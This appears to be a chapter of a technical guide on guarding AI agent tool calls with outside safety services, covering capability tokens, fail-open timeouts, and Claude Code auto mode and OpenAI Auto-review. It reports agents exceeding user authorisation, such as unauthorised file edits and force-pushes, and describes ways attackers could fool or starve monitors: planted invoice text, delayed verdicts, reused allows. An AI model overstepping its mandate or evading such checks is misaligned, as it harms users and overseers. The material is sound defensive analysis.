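A credential can limit what a remote allow can do. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one designed for cloud services. A macaroon grants access to a service under a list of conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition before passing it on, but can't remove one. For example, if a startup claims to want only a user's address book, the user can give it a macaroon that works for nothing else (Hacking Distributed, 2014).

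The method relies on HMAC, a function that computes a fingerprint from a text and a secret key. Suppose the company's mail server has a secret key *K*. It computes these values for a macaroon with two conditions:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "recipient is a listed contact")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "no attachments")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions and only the last value, *s*₂. Its holder can add a third condition by using *s*₂ as the key for the next step. The holder would need *s*₁ to remove the ban on attachments, and nobody can work out *s*₁ from *s*₂. The mail server has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any tampering.

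A third-party caveat requires fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues mention approval by an abuse-detection service and a virus scan as examples. The company's mail server could add "the safety service has approved this email" as a third condition. The service's approval would meet that condition, but the other two would still apply, so even a malicious service couldn't release an email to a stranger. This builds the rule for the "open to advice" list into the credential.

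Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it within its conditions, so the runtime should keep it away from the model. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older public-key systems could express the same rules, and that the advantages of macaroons are efficiency and ease of adoption.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies related ideas to AI agents. A policy engine checks each proposed tool call against the owner's rules and issues a signed token if they permit it. The token names the agent, session, action and resource, and limits how long and how often the agent can use it. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. These tokens do carry permission, because the policy engine follows rules that the owner wrote.

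One agent can pass part of its authority to another, but can't increase it. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of permitted calls, *e* the expiry and *d* the number of times agents may still pass the authority on. The new token, marked with a prime, has to satisfy:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. The owner marks sources as trusted, such as the user's own instructions, and AgentCap rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. If the accounts company trusted its supplier register but not its invoices, this check would stop the payment to the account in the grey line.

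Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured the effect on two public collections of prompt-injection tests, AgentDojo with 949 attacks and InjecAgent with 1,054.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
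| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, and issuing or checking a token took less than a tenth of a millisecond. But agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, because the rules sometimes blocked useful calls. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers also wrote the policies from the tests' own tool and task descriptions, so a company's policy may fit its daily work less well.

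An outside detector might catch some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o with such a system in place. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which involves no tool call. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or text from a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

### Removing forged results at the border

Email systems have long had to deal with forged verdicts. When a message arrives, the receiving organisation's server checks whether it came from the domain it names and records the result in a header called Authentication-Results, which the organisation's other mail software relies on. But a sender can put the same header, marked "pass", in a message before sending it.

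RFC 8601 (Kucherawy, 2019), the internet standard for this header, deals with forged results at the organisation's border. Each result includes the name of the system that produced it. The receiving server must delete any result that arrives from outside under an internal system's name, so software further inside never receives the forged one. The server can then add its own result.

An agent runtime can do the same. Before it checks a tool call, it should delete any field in the model's output that looks like a verdict, an approval or a signature check, and then add the results it obtained itself. The OpenClaw gateway flaw arose because the gateway skipped this step and accepted approval fields that the caller had filled in.

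RFC 8601 also warns that a "pass" doesn't make a message trustworthy, since spammers can correctly sign spam from their own domain. A signed verdict has the same limit. If the service's detector wrongly judges the 4,800-euro payment safe, the service will sign an allow with the right hash, agent and one-time number, and the first five verification steps will succeed.

Xu and colleagues measured how much damage a mistake in trusted data can do. Their system had no unsafe outcomes in 9,584 security tests when its tool descriptions were correct. When they wrongly marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of those tests ended in an unsafe action, although the system's cryptographic checks still worked. For the accounts agent, a valid signature wouldn't stop the forger's payment, though it would help the company prove which service had approved it.

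## Handling timeouts, errors and outages

Sometimes the safety service gives no usable answer because its servers are down, the company's access token has expired, or the reply comes too late. The rules in "Combining the service's answer with local policy" apply only to usable answers, so the company needs another rule for these cases. A runtime fails open if it lets the call through without a usable answer, and fails closed if it stops the call.

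An allow is evidence because the service has examined the call. When the service doesn't respond, the runtime has no such evidence, so it must never treat the lack of a response as an allow. Otherwise, a loose network cable could release every call that the owner has marked for automatic approval.

The owner can instead choose a fallback F (allow 0, ask 1, deny 2) for each kind of call. When no answer arrives, the result is max(L, F), where L is the local answer. With F = 0, a marked call still waits for a person, while a call that local policy allows can go ahead on the company's authority.

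Setting F to 2 everywhere would be simple, but then the agent could do nothing during an outage, not even save a draft. Claude Code's auto mode once had this problem. According to Anthropic, when a login token expired, every request to the classifier failed, and auto mode denied every action it had to check until someone refreshed the token. If such failures are frequent, staff may disconnect the check.

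### What Copilot Studio does

When an agent in Copilot Studio checks a tool call with an outside detector, the detector has one second to reply. If it doesn't reply in time, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft's September 2025 announcement of the feature. Copilot Studio runs the check only for agents that use generative orchestration, where a model chooses the tools, and skips it for older "classic" agents.

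An administrator can use "Set error behavior" to choose what happens after a late reply or an error. The default lets the agent respond, and the stricter option blocks the query. Pangea's instructions for connecting CrowdStrike's AIDR detector label the default "fail-open".

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether the stricter option applies to late replies. The setup page offers the option for late replies, but also states, without exception, that the tool runs as planned if no decision arrives within one second. As of June 2026, Microsoft's developer guide also tells providers that the agent treats a late reply as an allow. CrowdStrike, however, says that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator chose. CrowdStrike's account is more plausible because the option explicitly covers late replies, but an administrator should confirm it with a test detector that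 waits two seconds before replying.

The administrator should also check the current instructions. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, an IT company, gave 10 December 2025 as the general release date, but in February 2026 Microsoft's setup page still described a preview.

### What Claude Code does

Claude Code also doesn't block a call by default when a hook fails. If a web hook can't connect or receives an HTTP status outside the 200–299 success range, Claude Code records an error and continues. It does the same when a successful response contains plain text instead of the expected data. If the hook times out, Claude Code cancels it and discards its output. Web hooks time out after 600 seconds by default, so a stalled service could delay each call by ten minutes unless the owner sets a shorter limit.

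When a hook fails, Claude Code still runs the call through its normal permission checks, whereas Copilot Studio by default runs the tool. Suppose the detector stops responding just as an agent is about to email a supplier. By default, Copilot Studio would send the email. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person would get the usual prompt, and a deny rule would still block the email.

This protection depends on the owner's permission settings. If the owner writes a rule allowing all emails to suppliers and relies on the hook to catch the bad ones, those emails will go through when the hook fails. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode that skips nearly all prompts. If the hook fails in that mode, little protection remains besides the written deny and ask rules.

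An owner can make the hook fail closed by setting `"onFailure": "block"`, which requires version 2.1.295 or later. Claude Code then blocks the call after a timeout, a failed connection, an unsuccessful status or an unreadable reply. But an empty reply with a successful status still counts as "no decision", so the call continues to the normal checks. The setting works for web hooks and for hooks that run a command, but not for hooks that call a tool on a connected server, so the call continues if that server is disconnected.

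Hooks that run a command can also fail without blocking the call. By convention, a program reports failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code normally treats that code as a non-blocking error. Only code 2 blocks the call by default. If the file path is mistyped, the check never runs. Setting `"onFailure": "block"` stops the call in both cases, and the owner can test this by temporarily removing the script.

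The `onFailure` setting offers only "continue" and "block". An owner who wants a person to decide can have the hook run a small program that contacts the service, waits up to five seconds, and returns "ask" if no valid verdict arrives. The hook can have a ten-second limit and `"onFailure": "block"` in case the program crashes.

### Products that fail closed

When the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code's own auto mode generally denies the action, which is stricter than its treatment of a failed outside hook. When Anthropic's servers run the check, the denial message indicates whether a retry can help, and Claude Code sometimes waits before letting the model continue. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code ends the turn. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, Claude Code can ask the user to decide in an interactive session.

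GitLab's tool governance also fails closed. If its governance service has a persistent error while looking up the rules, the agent receives no tools. This is safe but drastic, because the agent loses even its read-only tools. Failing closed also doesn't protect tools that have no rule, which GitLab may allow by default.

### Lessons from browsers and servers

Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents did. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuing organisation can revoke, for example if someone steals the site's private key. Browsers used to query the issuer to check whether a certificate was still valid, and they accepted the certificate if they got no response.

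*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley on his blog ImperialViolet, explains why browsers didn't insist on an answer when they asked a certificate's issuer whether the certificate had been revoked. Wi-Fi networks in places such as hotels often block other sites until the user has signed in on a secure page, so the browser can't reach the issuer to check that page's certificate. Issuers also have outages. If browsers had insisted on an answer, secure pages would have stopped working in both cases.

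But an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually block the revocation check too, so Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow. The median successful check took about 300 milliseconds, but some took much longer, which raised the average to nearly a second. A safety service with similar delays would often miss Copilot Studio's limit.

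Chrome's developers planned to drop most online checks and send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. To defeat the list, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. A company can likewise keep what it needs for its most important decisions on its own systems. The accounts agent's supplier register is kept there, so an outage of the outside service doesn't affect it.

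Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a group of machines, lets owners choose what happens when each outside checker fails. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the default is to reject a change if the checker fails or doesn't reply within ten seconds. The owner can set the wait anywhere from one to 30 seconds, and can let changes through instead of rejecting them. In one example in the documentation, ordinary changes go through when the checker fails, but changes to access rights are rejected. Certain users have a "breakglass" permission to bypass the stricter check, so a broken checker doesn't lock everyone out.

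Kubernetes (2022) suggests the same division between critical and less critical controls. Failing closed prevents an attacker from bypassing a check by disabling it, but it can disrupt the cluster. Cisco warns that if an owner forgets to exempt Kubernetes' own components, one failed request to a checker can stop those components from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster. For the same reason, the staff who repair the accounts agent's connection to its safety service shouldn't need that service's approval for the repair.

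Envoy, a program that passes network traffic between services, has a similar setting for its external authorisation check. If the check itself fails, Envoy rejects the request unless the owner has turned on `failure_mode_allow`.

### Ten unanswered calls a day

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and the safety service is available 99.9% of the time. We would expect 10,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10 calls a day to go unanswered. The number without an answer in time may be higher, because a provider's availability figure may not count slow replies as failures. If another 0.5% of replies miss the time limit, that adds about 50 calls a day.

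Failures also tend to come in blocks. Over 30 days, 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and if it all comes at once, roughly 300 consecutive calls go unanswered. Retrying the check helps with brief, unrelated faults. If each attempt fails independently one time in 1,000, both attempts fail for only 0.01 calls a day, but during a long outage the second attempt fails too.

Random silence adds little risk even if the runtime fails open. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 calls are harmful, and the service wrongly allows one in ten of the harmful calls it checks. Let *q* be the chance that a harmful call gets no answer. The expected number of harmful calls that get past the service is

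10 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1).

With ordinary faults, *q* is 0.001 and the result is 1.009 harmful calls a day. Almost all of these come from the service's own mistakes, and failing open adds only about one every 16 weeks.

If an attacker can delay the check for every harmful call, *q* is 1 and all ten get past. The service still answers 99.8% of calls, so its availability figure looks almost normal. Ordinary faults also leave about ten harmless calls unanswered, so about half of the day's unanswered calls are now harmful, and a missing answer is itself a warning sign.

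An attacker might delay a verdict by flooding the service with requests, using up the company's quota or planting a very long document. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode gets no verdict when a conversation is too long for its classifier to review, or when a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. An attacker who can plant text might be able to trigger either failure. Auto mode doesn't approve the action in these cases, so the attacker could interrupt the agent's work but not get a harmful call approved.

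The table shows what each product does with the ten unanswered calls.

| Fallback | Ten calls affected by ordinary faults | If an attacker can delay the check |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, default | All ten tools run | The harmful call runs |
| Copilot Studio, set to block | All ten are blocked, if the setting covers late replies | The attacker can disrupt work |
| Claude Code, default | The normal permission checks decide | The harmful call runs only if those checks allow it |
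| Claude Code, `"onFailure": "block"` | All ten are blocked | The attacker can disrupt work |
| GitLab | The agent loses all its tools if the error persists | The attacker may be able to stop all tool use |

The company's log should record "no answer", with its cause, separately from "allow" and "deny". Kubernetes similarly counts rejections caused by a failed checker separately from a checker's own refusals. Copilot Studio keeps audit logs of every interaction with the outside detector, which can help an administrator find missed deadlines. A cluster of timeouts around one supplier's invoices deserves investigation even if the daily total is normal.

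### Choosing what happens to each call

The right fallback depends on whether the company can undo the action and how much harm a delay would cause. The table applies only to calls that local policy hasn't already denied.

| Can the company undo it? | Cost of delay | If no answer arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, quickly | Any | Proceed, and log the call as unchecked | Save a draft reply |
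| No | Low for a few hours | Queue the call | Pay a registered supplier 900 euros that are due next week |
| No | High, and someone can review it now | Ask a person | Email a supplier's listed contact about a delivery due today |
| No | Low because the agent can do without the action, or nobody can review it in time | Block | Open a page on a supplier's website |

The email and the web page are on the "open to advice" list, so they should never proceed without an answer. The draft and the 900-euro payment are on the "settled locally" list, so the company could let both proceed. Holding the payment has almost no downside, though, and gives the service another chance to detect a problem.

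A queued call to pay an invoice needs fresh checks before it runs, because the accounts department may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. The queue should also have a deadline, after which a person decides whether to run the call.

Asking a person works only for a small number of calls. If all 300 calls from the 43-minute outage went to one employee, a request would arrive about every nine seconds. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so many extra prompts are unlikely to get careful attention. The prompt should at least include a notice that the safety service didn't respond, so the reviewer doesn't assume the service has checked the call.

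A verdict may also arrive after the deadline. The runtime should ignore a late allow, because it has already applied the fallback. If a late deny arrives while the call is still queued, the runtime can cancel the call. If the call has already run, someone should investigate.

### Reusing earlier verdicts

A runtime could keep working through an outage by reusing the service's saved verdicts. Browsers did something similar with certificate checks. According to ImperialViolet (2014), an issuer's signed statement that a certificate was valid typically lasted a few days, so a browser could go on accepting a certificate after the issuer had revoked it. The protocol that browsers preferred also returned the status of just one certificate, so a saved answer didn't help with a certificate the browser hadn't checked before (ImperialViolet, 2014).

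Saved allows are riskier for an agent, because an attacker may be able to influence both the first call and the outage. Suppose the runtime saves each allow by tool and recipient. The attacker gets the agent to send a harmless email to a supplier's contact, then delays the service and has the agent send the same contact another supplier's prices. The saved allow covers the second email because the tool and recipient match, but the service has never examined its text.

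When a command running in Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment, requests network access, auto mode's classifier can reuse an earlier allow for the same host and port. The allow lasts only until new content enters the conversation, because that content might change what the agent does next. If the user changes the permission mode or rules, Claude Code discards all saved verdicts. A denial based on the request itself lasts for the rest of the turn in an interactive session, or for the rest of the run in an unattended one.

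The accounts company could save denials in the same way. A saved denial can prolong a false alarm, but it can't release a harmful call. A saved allow would be reasonably safe only for an identical action, under the same policy version and with no new content in the conversation. Few emails would meet those conditions, so saved allows would rarely keep the agent working during an outage. It's simpler to use each allow once and treat a call as unanswered if the service can't give a new verdict.

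## Deciding whether a remote allow may replace a human approval

The prompt-skipping variant from "Combining the service's answer with local policy" lets an owner accept a remote allow in place of human approval for some calls. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on how well the service judges the calls and how carefully a person would have reviewed them.

A service can take over the decision only if the owner has knowingly delegated it, even if the service judges harm better than a person does (see "Deciding what local policy must settle, whatever the service says").

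### How much a person's approval is worth

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove they're careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for being poor rather than dangerous.

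Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

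The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so a tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

This is the best evidence for letting a remote allow replace a prompt, though it comes from the company that sells the product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

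Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken their own rules. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users had a rule in June 2026 that allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among OpenAI's staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command that began with "python". An owner should therefore compare a remote check with what people actually do when asked for approval, including the prompts they have switched off.

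### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic says it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

The design sorts actions into three tiers, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out in March:

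- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules allow. These run without a classifier check.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files in the project folder. These also skip the classifier, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier reviews these.

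Claude Code applies the owner's deny and ask rules before it consults the classifier, so a matching deny rule blocks a call and a matching ask rule produces a prompt regardless of what the classifier would have returned. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, also take effect first. While auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the commands most capable of damage bypass the classifier.

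Local rules have gaps too. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match a push with an option between those two words. A narrow allow rule can also let through a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee. Owners can close the second gap with the `classifyAllShell` setting, which suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode.

#### Two stages and a restricted view

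The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, raising the miss rate on one test set from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer interruptions.

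Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a call. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because planted text usually arrives in them. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

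Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address. The classifier never receives the file and doesn't need it, because sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned is wrong whatever prompted it. But withholding the file also means the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a search, the classifier can't check whose job it is. With the same design, the grey line on the invoice couldn't directly influence the accounts agent's classifier, but the classifier also couldn't detect that the account number came from that line.

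Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on the test of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

#### Hard denies

The classifier follows written rules of differing strength. A hard deny blocks an action even if the user asks for it, and by default it covers sending data or secrets to outside destinations. An exception in the settings or a specific request from the user overrides a soft deny. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, but an explicit request to force-push that branch does.

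These rules are ordinary sentences that a model interprets. A user's request can't override a hard deny, but the rule still fails if the classifier doesn't recognise what the action does. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules in centrally managed settings, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. An owner can also accidentally remove the default rule against sending data out, because a custom hard-deny list replaces it unless the list includes the entry `"$defaults"`.

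### What Anthropic's tests measured

The 0.4% false positive rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 17% false negative rate comes from 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

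In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as approval for a force-push.

Anthropic describes the 17% as a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode as a drop-in replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

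In the broader August tests, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Serious here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

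Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand, so the results on a secret set are better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An owner should therefore test a service again after each update, even if the update improves it overall.

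### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned tests from a company called Trajectory Labs, which planted instructions in material the agent would read. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

Zero successes don't mean a success rate of zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits the result at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

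(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 720 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent. If a model recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise it the other nine times. If the outcome depended entirely on the scenario, the test would contain only 72 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. The truth is probably somewhere between. When every scenario has *m* runs, the effective number of attempts is

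*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *r* measures how similar the runs of one scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* were 0.5, the 720 attempts would count as about 131, and the limit would be 2.3%. A test with 720 different scenarios would have been far more informative.

Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can try many wordings against the current system would reuse the one that works.

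The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, leaving it almost none to stop. According to Anthropic, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off, which is less than one success in 720.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation of the result. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August, a researcher named Rehberger published an injection that succeeded against auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

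### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's general aim was clear but its limits weren't. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request had an exact list of the items the agent was allowed to touch, and those items sat among similar ones that belonged to other people or other work.

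The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a false-negative rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%).

Much of this came from actions the classifier never reviewed. In 93 cases the agent edited a file in the project folder, which auto mode permits without a check, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, so when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it edited the list directly. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (32%).

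Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable, because they designed their tasks to fall at the boundary of what the user had authorised. They also tested only one model, in artificial environments, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Their result still matters to an owner whose agent often gets vague requests. In their comparison of whole tasks, auto mode raised the share that finished safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

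Two of their findings apply to the accounts agent. If the company kept its supplier register as a file in the agent's working folder, an exemption for routine edits would let the agent register a forger without any check. The classifier was also more likely to miss an unauthorised action on a single named item than one on a whole group, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. A payment to one wrong account is a small, precise action that looks routine.

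### Commands with hidden effects

A checker that reads only the text of a command may also lack the facts it needs. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a checker that first runs each command in an isolated container. Caper then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and restores the previous state if the reviewer blocks the command.

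The comparison of Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. The results therefore concern auto mode's design, and Anthropic's own classifier model might do better.

| Approval method | Harmful outcomes in 682 general coding tasks | Harmful outcomes in 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
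| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, connected as a hook | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The first row comes from a simpler agent program, so the best comparison is between the other two. Wu and colleagues paired each hidden-harm task with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. Caper's advantage came from better evidence about what the command would do. It didn't come from blocking more of everything, since Caper's hook blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins and auto mode blocked 3.9%.

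An outside service with this kind of evidence might deserve more trust than a tired reviewer. But the container can't undo an email or a bank transfer, and a malicious program might run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks the network. It must ask before going outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature sends such requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person. Actions the sandbox already permits get no review.

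OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't widen the sandbox or weaken protected folders. But the owner has still delegated approvals, since each approved action would otherwise have waited for a person. In effect, an owner who turns on Auto-review marks every eligible request for automatic release.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look up missing context without changing anything. Such a reviewer could trace a new account number used by the accounts agent back to an invoice, which auto mode's classifier couldn't do, but it would also receive the text planted in that invoice.

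After a denial, Codex passes the reason to the agent and tells it not to seek the same outcome another way. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of one turn. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the reviewer reduces approval requests to people with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. People therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

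An approval rate of 99% doesn't show that the reviewer is accurate, any more than the users' 97% shows that they are careless. On artificial tests with known answers, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test included other attacks, such as deletions. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses in the broader test minor. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the team doesn't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

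Trajectory Labs ran its attacks against Codex too. Anthropic reports that 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. A competitor commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon afterwards. Even so, the test shows that a separate reviewer can stop about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against a more vulnerable model.

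### Ten harmful calls in 10,000

Suppose again that an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. At Anthropic's March error rates, the classifier lets through 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 harmful calls on average and blocks the other 8.3. It also blocks 9,990 × 0.004, or about 40, harmless calls. Only about one block in six stops a harmful call, so staff who investigate blocks will mostly find false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is under half a percent.

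The miss rate would be higher against an attacker who searches for wordings that pass. If it rose to 90%, nine of the ten harmful calls would get through.

Suppose local rules forbid eight of the ten, whatever the service returns. The service's mistakes then matter only for the other two, so the averages fall to 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The table also includes a reviewer who catches as few harmful calls as Anthropic's testers did.

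| Reviewer | Share of harmful calls missed | Harmful calls that run, without local rules | With local rules that forbid 8 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| A person like the testers | 86.4% | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Classifier, Anthropic's March figure | 17% | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| Classifier, determined attacker | 90% (assumed) | 9 | 1.8 |

On these figures, good local rules with an inattentive person let through as many harmful calls as the classifier alone. Using the local rules and the classifier together lets through a fifth as many. Under attack, however, nearly all the protection comes from the local rules.

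The calculation assumes that the classifier is no worse on the two remaining calls than on the other eight. That may be optimistic, because local rules tend to stop the obvious cases, such as a payment to an unregistered account, and leave the ones that need judgement. At worst, the classifier would miss both remaining calls and two would run.

### When a remote allow can skip the prompt

An owner can compare the cost of a person's review with the harm it prevents. Let *h* be the share of calls of one kind that are harmful, *s* the service's miss rate, *p* the person's miss rate, *L* the average loss from a harmful call and *c* the cost of one human review. Replacing the person saves money on average if

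*h* × (*s* − *p*) × *L* < *c*.

If the person misses more harmful emails than the service does, the left side is negative and the service is the better choice whatever the size of the loss. If the person misses fewer, the choice depends on the loss. Suppose one email in 1,000 is harmful, the service misses 17% of harmful emails, the person misses 5%, and a review costs one euro of staff time. The two sides are then equal at a loss of about 8,300 euros. The company could let the service release emails that might cost it 2,000 euros, but a person should read those that might cost 50,000.

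This result is fragile. If an attacker made one email in 100 harmful and raised the service's miss rate to 90%, the break-even loss would fall to about 118 euros. The company should do the calculation for an attack as well as for a normal week.

A remote allow can reasonably replace a prompt when all of these conditions hold:

1. Local rules limit what a wrong allow could do. For the accounts agent, they restrict emails to a supplier's listed contact and forbid attachments.
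2. The service receives the information that decides whether the call is harmful. For an email, that includes the full text.
3. The company has tested the service on its own kind of calls. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 different harmful emails with no misses to support a miss rate below 5%, and about 300 for a rate below 1%.
4. The service does at least as well as the people it replaces, or the calculation above favours it. The company can measure its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a harmful request that can't run.
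5. The company can afford the worst loss that the local rules allow, including from many bad calls in one day.
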